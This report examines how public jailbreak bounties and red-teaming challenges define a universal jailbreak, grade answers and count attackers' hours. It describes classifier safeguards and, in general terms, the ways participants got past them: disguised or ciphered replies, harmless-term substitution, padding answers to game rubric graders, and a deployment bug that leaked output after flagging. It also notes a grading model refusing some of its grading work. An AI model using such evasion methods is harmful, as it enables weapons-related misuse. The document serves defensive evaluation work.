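# Human red-teaming hours and the time to a universal jailbreak in bug bounties and public challenges

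## What a universal jailbreak is and how public programmes look for one

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it under agreed rules to find out how it fails. When the attackers are people rather than programs, the organisers usually report the result with a measure of the effort involved, in hours, attempts or participants. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pay outsiders to red-team their models through bug bounties, which software companies have long used to reward people who report security flaws. Governments also red-team models with their own specialists. Several of the best-known programmes look only for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of the forbidden questions in a domain such as biological weapons.

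### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, lists the main ones in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026): training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that check prompts and answers, and monitors that follow the model's reasoning as it works out an answer. Refusal training changes the model itself, whereas filters and monitors are separate from it and can be replaced without retraining.

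Most of these filters are classifiers, which are separate models or probes that read a conversation and block it when it looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic with two of them. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates at each token (a word or a piece of one) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. Both classifiers learned from examples that a language model wrote to fit a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For instance, high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.

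A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent questions. Attackers learned to make the model reply in disguised language that looked harmless to a classifier checking only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that checks the question and answer together.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some are crude, such as the very long prompts and odd capitalisation mentioned in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the Anthropic blog post that accompanied the paper by Sharma and colleagues. Classifiers that screen prompts and answers make jailbreaking harder, because the prompt has to seem harmless to the filter and still be clear to the model, and the answer has to get past the filter and still be useful to the attacker.

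### Why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks

Most of these programmes address the fear that a person without scientific training could use a model to complete a long technical process, such as making a chemical or biological weapon, that they would fail at without help. Sharma and colleagues set out three conditions a model must meet to make a real difference to such a person. Its answers must be reliable, because a non-expert cannot tell a correct protocol from a wrong one. It must help with the vast majority of the separate questions that come up along the way. Its answers must also be detailed and specific, since general knowledge is available elsewhere. A universal jailbreak makes the model meet all three conditions, in effect turning it into a version without safeguards.

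A simple calculation shows how much the second condition matters. Sharma and colleagues sketch a process of N steps. At each step the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, a figure taken from the best performer in their bounty, and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information is worthless, the attacker needs a detailed answer at every step. For a ten-step process, the chance of that is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. At 95% per step it would be about 60%. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. A universal jailbreak violates the independence assumption, because an attacker whose method works on one question can expect it to work on the next.

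The argument is about novices and is weaker for other attackers. A trained chemist who lacks one step of a procedure needs only a jailbreak that works on that one question. A programme that looks only for universal jailbreaks can therefore find none and still leave that chemist's chances of success largely untested.

Developers and testers also set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. Sharma and colleagues require it to work on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, requires more than three quarters of the harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) asked for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its questions, starting from a clean chat. An attack that got answers to eight of the ten questions would count as universal for FAR.AI but not for OpenAI, so "no universal jailbreak"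 is a stronger claim under FAR.AI's threshold than under OpenAI's.

### Single answers and success rates

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) contrasts universal jailbreaks with narrow ones, which depend on the details of one question or context. A screenshot of a model explaining something it should not have explained is evidence of at least a narrow jailbreak, but it may not be evidence of a universal one, because the same trick may fail on the next question. OpenAI's 2025 programme offered $25,000 to the first person to answer all ten of its questions with one universal prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to answer them with several prompts. Both winners would have obtained the same ten answers, so the extra $15,000 was for a method that others could reuse.

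Attack success rate is another measurement, the share of a fixed set of prompts that succeed. For its blog post, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaking prompts and ran them against Claude with and without classifiers; 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The test is easy to repeat and good for comparing two versions of a system, but it is a poor guide to whether a universal jailbreak exists, because it averages over attacks. Suppose 1,000 strategies were each tried on the same ten questions, and 1% of the attempts succeeded. Those 100 successes could come from ten strategies that each worked on all ten questions, or from 100 strategies that each worked on only one, in which case none of them is a universal jailbreak.

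People also try something else when a model blocks them, which a fixed set of prompts cannot do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives this as a reason for holding competitions, which let evaluators study what dedicated adversaries find against models that already resist the known attacks. But using people makes the results hard to compare, because no two groups try the same things for the same length of time.

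### Four kinds of programme

In an invitation-only bounty, people apply and the developer chooses who takes part. Sharma and colleagues ran one through HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties. Of the 800 people who applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 of those were active, meaning that they made at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had about two months, a description of the system's architecture, and ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions it answered. The paper gives the number of participants and reports, the total paid out ($95,000) and an estimate of the hours worked, but withholds some details of the classifiers for security.

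Most bounties publish far less than that. Anthropic's current bounty is open all year to accepted participants and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Under its non-disclosure agreement, participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, the models under test or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing private programme in July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000. It also requires a non-disclosure agreement, and its announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the hours they spent.

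Anyone can enter an open challenge. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. An automatic grader compared each answer with an unguarded model's to determine whether it was detailed enough to pass. After two days, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Some of those who passed every level had not, in Anthropic's judgement, used a universal jailbreak.

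Challenges of this type tend to produce the most complete figures, covering days, participants, chats, hours and prizes, but the totals depend on who counts as a participant. Anthropic's headline figure of about 3,700 hours covers the 339 people who passed at least one question. A footnote gives more than 10,000 hours for all 13,960 users who tried the demo. The write-up gives the days on which the winners succeeded, but not how long each of them had worked.

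A standing arena is a website that runs one challenge after another and where participants build up a record. Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon, runs the best-known one. It has a live leaderboard and a rating for each participant, and its challenges stay open after the prizes have been won. The rules ban automated tools, so people have to write every submission by hand. In spring 2025 the arena hosted the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions, and new targets appeared each week. Participants scored a "break" for making a particular model show a particular forbidden behaviour, and each person could score a given break only once.

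Arenas publish very large counts of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that contest, reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants. An attempt, here and below, is one query submitted to the system under attack. A server can count attempts exactly, but the count is a poor measure of time, because ten attempts may take ten minutes of idle variation or a week of thought. The successful attempts are not universal jailbreaks either. The closest the rules came was a $300 bonus for the first person to break every target behaviour of a wave on one model, and they did not require a single method. The format is still growing, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a new version of the arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money.

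Government experts also run timed tests, with fewer people than a public programme. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, works with leading developers to stress-test their safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time its specialists took to find a universal jailbreak, from ten minutes for one system to more than seven hours for another. There are no prizes, and nobody has to estimate a crowd's hours. However, the report does not name the models, so a reader cannot match a time to a product or check it against what a bounty found on the same system. The times are also for experts, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the harder of the two, but does not estimate how much longer.

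### Pooled hours and finder's hours

The 3,700 hours of Anthropic's open challenge are pooled hours, the total spent by all participants, successful or not, while the seven hours of UK AISI are finder's hours, the time a successful participant personally spent on the attack. Both figures measure effort against safeguards, but they are not directly comparable.

Suppose that 100 people attack a model for 20 hours each, and one of them finds a universal jailbreak at the very end. The pooled time is 2,000 hours and the finder's time is 20 hours, so the safeguards look a hundred times stronger by the first measure. Neither figure is the time that the next attacker should expect to need. The pooled time includes a lot of repetition, because many of the 100 will have started with the same well-known tricks, and the finder may have been the most skilled of the group or only the luckiest.

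Now suppose that ten people attack the same model for 200 hours each and find nothing. The pooled hours are again 2,000. But this second programme tested what happens when a person keeps going for weeks, which the first did not, and it tested far fewer people's ideas. A report that gave only the total would not show this difference.

Some sources give both the total hours of testing and the hours spent by the person who found an attack. Cunningham and colleagues report 1,736 pooled hours against their final system, and 30 hours for the finder of the one serious attack, which was not universal. More often, sources publish only a total. In June 2026 Anthropic stated that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had tested the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 "for thousands of hours in total", and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. That total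 combines the hours of government specialists and company staff, with no indication of how long any of them worked alone.

A developer or regulator would like to know the chance that a particular kind of attacker succeeds after a particular amount of work, and how quickly that chance rises with more work. None of the four kinds of programme measures this directly. They produce tallies, so the question is what one can infer from those about how the chance of success depends on effort.

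## Deciding what counts as success

The organisers of a programme must define a successful attack before anyone can count the hours it took. They choose which questions the model must not answer, what counts as a full answer, how close an attacker must come to that standard, how many of the questions a single strategy must work on, and who grades the answers. The results depend heavily on these choices. The reports from Anthropic's first bounty contain no universal jailbreak by one reasonable criterion and nine or more by another.

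### The target questions

The ten questions that Sharma and colleagues set in that bounty differed greatly in difficulty. Only four reports answered the hardest question with at least half the detail given by a version of the model without safeguards, while more than 30 answered the easiest to that standard. If all ten questions had been as easy as that one, some reports might well have answered the whole set.

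Sharma and colleagues advise organisers to pick questions that a malicious actor would need answered. Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has followed this advice, because most developers keep their questions secret. One exception is the first question of Anthropic's open challenge in February 2025, which was about protective equipment for someone working with a nerve agent. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, found that DeepSeek's R1 model answered it without a jailbreak. A participant who got Claude to answer had therefore got past the classifiers, but had obtained mostly information that another public chatbot would provide.

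Question sets also change between tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions for the last two. It gave participants the old questions and their rubrics to practise on. New questions make it harder to pass with answers tailored to the old ones, but they could also account for some of the difference in the number of successful attacks between the earlier and later systems.

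### The standard for a full answer

A grader needs something to compare the attacker's answer with. Anthropic uses the answers of an unguarded model, which it turns into a rubric, a list of the points that a full answer would contain. Sharma and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. An unguarded model answers the target question five times.
2. A language model lists the key points of each answer, grouped by topic. A typical answer has between 8 and 18 topics. The list leaves out words from the question itself, and generally leaves out safety advice and common knowledge, so an attacker gets no credit for a refusal or for a restatement of the question.
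3. A language model merges the five lists into one rubric, keeping the topics that most of the answers share. Each topic is worth one point.
4. The unguarded answers are themselves scored against the merged rubric, and their average score becomes the standard for a full answer.
5. If the attacker's answer is in a cipher or another language, a language model turns it into plain English. Another then counts how many of the rubric's topics it covers.

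The bounty's pass mark was half the average score of the unguarded answers, rounded up. The paper includes one rubric with 12 topics, on which the unguarded answers averaged 9.2 points, so an answer that covered five topics passed.

This procedure measures how closely an answer resembles the unguarded model's. It doesn't include an expert check of whether the unguarded model was right, so if that model makes the same mistake in most of its five answers, an attacker will score points on the rubric for repeating it. The standard also depends on which unguarded model is used. A more capable model will probably give fuller answers, so "half detail" may require more information and be harder to reach in a test of a new model than it was in 2024.

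Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with and without two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A rubric of this kind would register only part of that damage, because it gives points for what an answer contains and deducts none for mistakes. Anthropic says the internal rubric for its current bounty considers accuracy as well as detail, but does not publish how it judges accuracy.

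### The pass mark

Participants in the first bounty submitted 113 reports. HackerOne or Anthropic set aside 17 as not applicable, another nine for attacking the wrong domain, and two because a resubmission had replaced them. Sharma and colleagues scored the remaining 85 against two pass marks, one requiring half as much detail as an unguarded model gives and the other requiring roughly as much.

When an answer needed only half the detail to count, no report contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six. When full detail was required, no report contained answers to more than five. Because attackers can use several jailbreaks together, Sharma and colleagues also combined each participant's best results across all of their reports. Even with these combined results, no participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions.

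The full-detail figures make the safeguards look much stronger, but the bounty gave participants little reason to seek full detail. It paid for answers that reached half detail, and participants learned only which answers had passed, not their scores. Someone whose answer passed with five points out of 12 gained nothing by improving it to nine. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. The half-detail result is therefore better tested. Cunningham and colleagues report that in later campaigns Anthropic added a small bonus for each answer that reached 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

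Half detail is easier to reach than full detail, so "nobody reached half detail" is a stronger claim about the safeguards than "nobody reached full detail". In their abstract, Cunningham and colleagues make the weaker claim about their final system, that no attack got answers to all eight questions that were "comparable in detail" to an undefended model's. In their results section, they make the stronger claim that no attack answered all eight at half detail.

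Anthropic's automated tests use the same kind of rubric with a lower pass mark. An answer must cover at least a quarter of the topics that an unguarded answer typically covers, with a minimum of two. On the 12-topic rubric, that would be three topics instead of five. A language model then checks whether the answer addresses the question, a step that Sharma and colleagues left out of the bounty. The attack success rates in Anthropic's blog post come from these automated tests, so they are not directly comparable with the bounty's results.

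### How many questions one strategy must answer

The main programmes differ in how many questions they ask and in how many of them an attack must answer.

| Programme | Questions answered | Other conditions | Pass mark for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty (Sharma and colleagues) | Ten of ten | One jailbreak for all ten | Half the unguarded model's score |
| Anthropic's open challenge, 2025 (Anthropic) | Eight of eight | One strategy for all eight | Enough overlap with an unguarded answer, in Claude's judgement |
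| "High-risk vulnerability" (Cunningham and colleagues) | More than five of eight | One attack | Half the unguarded model's score |
| GPT-5 bounty, 2025 (OpenAI) | Ten of ten | One prompt, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 bounty, 2026 (OpenAI) | Five of five | One prompt, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation | Not published |

When an attack has to work on every question, adding questions makes the challenge harder to win. A method with a 90% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, would work on all of five questions 59% of the time, but on all of ten only 35% of the time. If the questions were equally hard, OpenAI's move from ten questions to five made the challenge easier to win, and a period without a winner would be better evidence for the safeguards than with ten. Since July 2026 OpenAI has described the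 test only as a "predefined biosafety challenge", without giving the number of questions.

OpenAI's other conditions make its test harder. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires a single prompt, which is narrower than a strategy that the attacker can adapt to each question. The prompt has to work from a clean chat, so the attacker cannot use earlier messages to make the model more compliant. It must also avoid triggering moderation. An attack that got all five answers but triggered moderation would fail, although the answers alone would count by Anthropic's criteria. The announcement of OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* for ChatGPT agent, an earlier version of the programme, required a clean chat but did not mention moderation. The moderation condition makes sense for a company that can suspend an account once it notices an attack. OpenAI does not explain whether triggering moderation during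 the weeks of preparation would also disqualify an entry, or only triggering it during the final run.

The number of questions a jailbreak must answer and the detail required in each answer also interact. Sharma and colleagues claim in their abstract that nobody found a universal jailbreak that matched an unguarded model's detail on most of the questions. This is true, since no report answered more than five of the ten questions at full detail. It is also true that nobody answered all ten at half detail. But Cunningham and colleagues, citing the earlier paper's definition, loosen its "vast majority" of questions to "a majority". If the test is a majority of questions at half detail, at least nine reports from the first bounty would pass, provided that each used one strategy throughout.

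In the later campaigns, the number of successes depended heavily on how many questions an attack had to get answered. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and four of these vulnerabilities yielded answers to all eight questions at half detail. They found two in the next system, one of which yielded all eight answers, and one in the newest, which did not. Counting only complete successes would have left out nine high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest system and the only one in the newest.

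On the day Anthropic published the results of the first bounty, Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps in the protection. The developers chose the stricter test because they are concerned with novices, who need help at nearly every step. That is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the most serious finding, but it doesn't make partial ones unimportant.

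The bounty's results partly support Willison's objection. Four reports passed on even the hardest question, so someone who could read all 85 reports could have assembled a complete set of answers at half detail, although no single participant's report contained one. Sharma and colleagues combined reports only when they came from the same participant, which is a fair model of attackers who work alone but not of attackers who share what they find. A developer can largely meet the objection by publishing how many reports answered one question, how many answered two, and so on, as Sharma and colleagues did.

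### Who grades, and how grading goes wrong

In the first bounty, HackerOne's staff used Claude to grade each answer against its rubric. Participants also submitted decoded versions of disguised answers so that the grader could read them. If a report passed on at least two questions, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges from its logs and graded them again to guard against invented or edited answers. Participants could resubmit each report once after learning which answers had passed.

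These checks did not stop people from tailoring their submissions to the rubric. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports relied mainly on two methods. One was to replace the dangerous terms in a question with harmless ones, so that the model answered a related but innocent question. The other was to ask for very long answers, which were likely to mention some of the rubric's topics by chance. In one published example, a prompt that named neither the toxin in the target question nor its source scored eight out of 12. Another submission reached the pass mark of five by combining the answers to four general prompts, although two of those answers matched nothing in the rubric.

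Long answers worked partly because the grader was instructed to count a topic wherever it appeared, even in the middle of irrelevant text. This rule prevents an attacker from hiding a harmful answer inside a story, but it also means that padding an answer does not lower its score.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random 10% of the bounty prompts on an unguarded model, and only about 16% of the answers reached half detail. They write that participants had probably changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. They conclude that attackers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the safeguards, and that many passing answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

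If so, the half-detail results probably overstate how much useful help participants obtained. But this conclusion favours the developer, and Sharma and colleagues support it with examples rather than a count of the passing answers they judged harmless. They also accept that the rubric could have missed some harmful answers. It would have helped to check whether each answer really addressed the question, as the automated tests did, since they found that this check reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful. An organiser could also have a subject expert, ideally from outside the company, read the highest-scoring reports.

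In the open challenge of February 2025, the grader was Claude, which is trained to refuse harmful material, and it sometimes refused to grade. Anthropic found that this happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for question 4, and estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Most people who met a refusal tried again. Such errors make safeguards look stronger than they are, and a rare one can still matter if it stops a leading participant at the last level. Anthropic therefore regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed question 7 but not question 8. An interface bug caused the opposite error by letting some participants advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

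Even when every answer is graded correctly, someone still has to decide whether they all came from one strategy. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). In its final ruling four days later, Anthropic judged one of the four successful entries universal, one "borderline" and two not universal. The borderline entrant had put parts of the answer into the prompt for the last question and substantially changed the prompt for some of the others.

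The first objection is strong, because a novice would not know the answer in advance. The second is a matter of degree, since almost any strategy needs some adjustment between questions, and the published descriptions of the task did not settle how much was acceptable. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a universal jailbreak as a technique that works consistently "with a single input", which would rule out the borderline entry. Anthropic's account refers to prompting strategies, which could include it. Anthropic made the ruling even though its own safeguards were under attack, and a strict reading left it with one universal jailbreak to report instead of two. Organisers can avoid much of this difficulty by stating in advance which parts of a prompt may change between questions, and by asking an outsider to rule on close cases.

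The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first bounty also depends on a decision about one report that seemed at first to have succeeded. After investigating, Sharma and colleagues attributed its success to a fault in how Anthropic had deployed the system, not to a weakness in the classifier. The fault let the participant receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful.

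Counting only classifier failures is reasonable in a paper about how well classifiers work. The distinction matters much less to someone who wants to know whether the product was safe, because an attacker who gets the answers does not care which component failed. Cunningham and colleagues later wrote that infrastructure bugs can amount to effective jailbreaks, and recommended testing the system end to end. A developer who reports that no universal jailbreak was found should therefore say whether the claim covers only the classifiers or the complete system that customers use.

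## Measuring the hours attackers spend

Participants in a bug bounty work at home and at irregular times, so the organisers cannot watch them, but they do have a log of the time of each participant's queries. Anthropic calculated the total hours for its bounties from such logs, so the totals depend on the rule for converting query times into hours.

### From a log of queries to a number of hours

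Sharma and colleagues explain in an appendix how they estimated the hours participants worked. They divided time into equal buckets and counted a participant as working throughout any bucket in which the participant sent at least one query. They then multiplied the number of these buckets by the bucket length.

The bucket length greatly affects the measured time. Suppose a participant sends six queries, at minutes 0, 3, 4, 22, 47 and 49. With five-minute buckets, the queries fall into three buckets and count as 15 minutes of work. With 15-minute buckets, they still fall into three but count as 45 minutes. With 30-minute buckets, they fall into two and count as an hour. The total also depends on where the boundaries fall. If the five-minute boundaries all came two minutes later, the same queries would fall into four buckets and count as 20 minutes.

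Analysts of other logs often look at the gaps between actions instead. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014) recommends ending a session after an hour without activity, which would make the six queries one 49-minute session. It also advises analysts to plot the gaps in their own data first to check that short pauses and long breaks form two distinct groups.

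Sharma and colleagues set the bucket length using participants' own reports of their hours. Partway through the programme, they surveyed active participants about the hours they had worked, paying $50 per response and making clear that the payment did not depend on the answer. They then chose the bucket length that brought the total hours estimated from the 69 respondents' logs as close as possible to the total those respondents had reported, and applied that length to everyone's logs.

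Fitting the bucket length this way partly accounts for the time people spend thinking or writing between queries, because a longer bucket covers more of it. However, the length is fitted to the group's total time, not to each person's. With 15-minute buckets, someone who sends a query every minute for half an hour counts as working for 30 minutes, while someone who spends that half hour writing one prompt counts as working for 15. These errors may roughly cancel out in a large group, but the estimate for an individual can be badly wrong.

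### The interval around the estimate

The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's abstract and Anthropic's announcement is near the lower end of the interval. Using a low figure is cautious, because the failure to find a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence when the testing was shorter.

Sharma and colleagues first used bootstrapping to test how much the estimate depended on which 69 people had answered. They drew 69 names at random from the list of respondents, allowing repeats, fitted the bucket length to that group, and recalculated the hours for the whole programme. They did this 100,000 times. If a few unusual people strongly influence the fit, the results vary widely, because some draws omit those people and others count them two or three times.

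They also tested whether counting buckets is a good way to estimate hours, which the spread does not show, by using people whose answers they already had. They split the respondents at random into groups of 45 and 24, fitted the bucket length to the larger group, and used it to predict the total hours of the smaller one. They repeated this with 1,000 different splits and checked how wide a range of bootstrap results they needed to capture the reported total 90% of the time. They needed the middle 99.9% of the results, whereas the middle 90% would have been enough if the bootstrap had been reliable by itself. Without this correction, the published interval would have been much too narrow.

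The correction assumes that people who did not answer the survey worked in much the same way as those who did, and that the reported hours are accurate. If all respondents had overstated their hours by the same proportion, the test would not have detected it, because the predictions for the 24 would still have matched their reports.

### Errors in the reports and the logs

Sharma and colleagues warn that people may have overstated their hours, and research on web use gives some support for this. In *How we browse* (2021), participants' estimates of their daily browsing exceeded their logged time by an average of 4.5 hours, or 1.4 hours after adjusting for browsing on other devices. The size of that error probably doesn't carry over to a bounty, because recalling a daily habit is different from reporting the hours spent on one project.

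Sharma and colleagues fitted the buckets to participants' reports, so overstated hours would raise the total roughly in proportion. If participants overstated their hours by 8% on average, correcting for this would lower the bottom of the interval to about 3,000 hours. The overstatement would have to be 57% to bring the mean estimate of 4,720 hours down to the same level. The headline figure of 3,000 hours is therefore fairly safe against moderate exaggeration, but the mean estimate is less so.

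Logs can both overcount and undercount working time. *WeBWorK log files as a rich source of data on student homework* (2020), a study of an online homework system, notes that a generous cut-off for inactivity counts students' breaks as work. But the log also misses some of the time when a student thinks about a problem for an hour before submitting an answer. Red-teamers can do even more of their work outside the log. Some participants in the first bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks, and a log of queries to the target would not include those conversations. If people counted such work in their survey answers, the fitted buckets allow for it on average. An organiser should therefore tell respondents exactly which activities to include.

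Scripts can make the logs overstate human work, because a program that sends queries all night fills one bucket after another while its owner is asleep. To test for this, Sharma and colleagues removed queries that arrived at more than 1.5 times the highest manual rate, and their mean estimate changed by less than 150 hours, or about 3%. The effect was small partly because a bucket counts only once, however many queries it contains. The test would not detect a script that sends a query every few minutes, because its log would look like a person's.

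For their final system, Cunningham and colleagues followed the same method but used five-minute buckets. They give a total of 1,736 hours, with no interval, and don't explain why they changed the bucket length. With 15-minute buckets, the same logs would give a total between 1,736 and 5,208 hours. The total would be lowest if participants were always active in all three five-minute buckets within each 15 minutes or in none, and highest if they were only ever active in one of the three. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between 1,736 hours and the earlier 4,720 comes from the amount of testing and how much from the way Anthropic counted it.

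The finder's hours in the 2026 paper are participants' own reports of how long each attack had taken them to develop. The pooled hours are a count of buckets, so a ratio of the two mixes recollection with measurement. A developer could easily count the finder's buckets as well and publish both figures.

### Who counts as a participant

A total also depends on which participants are counted. The first bounty defined active participants as those with at least 15 queries, which excludes people who only looked around, and at least three blocks, which excludes people who used their access for ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues also wanted to exclude ordinary use, so they counted queries only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time.

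A filter based on refusals could miss a skilled attacker who learned early on how to avoid the classifiers. If that person's refusal rate was below 5%, the count would omit all of their queries. The filter also depends on the system under test, because a more sensitive classifier pushes more users over the 5% line. Two systems could receive the same number of queries from the same people and have different totals.

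The filter in Anthropic's open challenge had a much larger effect. It kept only the 339 people who had passed at least one question, and they averaged about 11 hours each. Anthropic's headline total leaves out the other 13,621 users, who together spent at least 6,300 hours, or roughly half an hour each.

Counting only the hours of people who passed the first question selects them by their success, so the total depends on how strong the safeguards are. With stronger safeguards, fewer people would have passed, and the reported total would have been lower even if everyone had worked just as long, falling to zero if nobody had passed. It is reasonable to leave out visitors who typed a few prompts and lost interest, and requiring a minimum number of queries does this without the same problem.

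### Attempts, calendar days and money

Hours are the most natural measure of how persistent an attacker would have to be, but they are difficult to record, and an expert's hour counts the same as a beginner's. Attempts are easier to count, and Cunningham and colleagues used them to compare four systems that had received different amounts of testing. Their main measure is high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. They expected the other measures, such as the shortest time to a discovery, to depend much more on how much testing each system had received.

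Counting attempts is misleading when people can easily generate more of them. Participants sent about 198,000 queries to the final system, or 114 per hour, which is nine or ten in each active five-minute bucket. At that speed, many of the queries were probably small variations on the previous one or came from scripts. If someone had sent another 198,000 useless variations, the discovery rate per query would have halved and the system would have looked twice as robust, even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

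Calendar days show how long a team may have to notice and fix an attack after a model's release, but they are a poor measure of effort unless the number of people is also known. Anthropic's first bounty lasted two months and its open challenge one week, yet people spent more than twice as many hours on the challenge as the mean estimate for the bounty. Nobody passed all eight levels of the challenge in the first five days. With a tenth as many participants, the same safeguards might have held for much longer.

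Bounty payouts are a poor measure of attackers' effort, because a programme in which hundreds of people work for months and find nothing may pay almost nothing. The cost of an attack is more informative, especially for automated attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of models, that finding a universal jailbreak by automated random search costs an average of about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one by this method, if one exists.

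These figures apply only to an attacker with FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, so an attacker who used one might succeed for less than $14,000. The cost of a random search also doesn't account for skill. Of 1,000 attacks that the researchers assembled at random, 63 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the 500 they assembled with expert guidance. Expertise made an attack about 12 times as likely to be universal, so two attackers with the same budget could get very different results.

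### Why automated tools make hours less informative

Human hours are a reasonable measure of effort when people write every prompt themselves, as the rules of Gray Swan's arena require. They are much less useful when a participant can spend an afternoon setting up a program that then writes and tests attacks for a week. If the analyst keeps the program's queries, the bucket method may count that week as human work. Removing them limits the count to the afternoon and leaves out most of the search.

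FAR.AI's test used several hundred thousand prompts, at least as many as people sent to Anthropic's final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques produced the prompts, so each one presumably took far less human time. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside their bounty found universal jailbreaks in one of the earlier systems with "substantial effort and automated tools". They do not say how many hours or how much computing this took, so a reader cannot compare that effort with the bounty's.

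Human hours remain worth reporting because people still choose which ideas to pursue and recognise when an attack is close to working. Where participants are allowed to use automated tools, a developer should also report the number of queries their programs sent and the cost of the computing. It should list the three figures separately, since there is no fixed way to convert them into a single total.

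### What to disclose about the count

Researchers who study smartphone use have a similar problem with logs. *Beyond Screen Time* (Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues, 2026) shows that small, often unreported choices in processing the same data lead to different results, so readers cannot tell whether two studies differ because of "behaviour or bookkeeping". In one of the paper's datasets, excluding 83 of 1,550 users for their unusually long records removed 22% of all recorded events. A few persistent participants could account for a similar share of the hours in a bounty.

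For a red-teaming programme, a useful report would include:

- the dates of the programme, the version of the system, and the harmful domain it covered. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories;
- the rule for including participants, the number of people it excluded, and the total with and without them;
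- the bucket length or inactivity cut-off, how the analysts chose it, and the total they would have obtained with a shorter and a longer one;
- the confidence interval, the number of people surveyed, and the activities they were told to include in their hours;
- the treatment of scripts and the share of queries they sent;
- the median participant's hours and those of the most persistent, as well as the total, since an estimate of how success depends on effort needs individual hours;
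- the finder's hours for each successful attack, from both the log and the finder's own report.

A developer could report most of this in a short paragraph, for example: "Between 1 March and 30 April, 140 people sent at least 15 queries each. We estimate that they worked 2,100 hours (90% interval 1,500 to 3,000), using ten-minute buckets fitted to reports from 60 of them. Including the 310 people who sent fewer queries would add 150 hours. The median participant worked for six hours and the most persistent for 130. Scripts sent 70% of the 250,000 queries."

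## Company bounties and challenges: the hours spent and what was found

Anthropic has published hours, attempts or both for seven rounds of testing by outside participants. OpenAI has published the rules and rewards of four biology bounties, but not their results. The table lists all eleven, with a dash for each missing figure.

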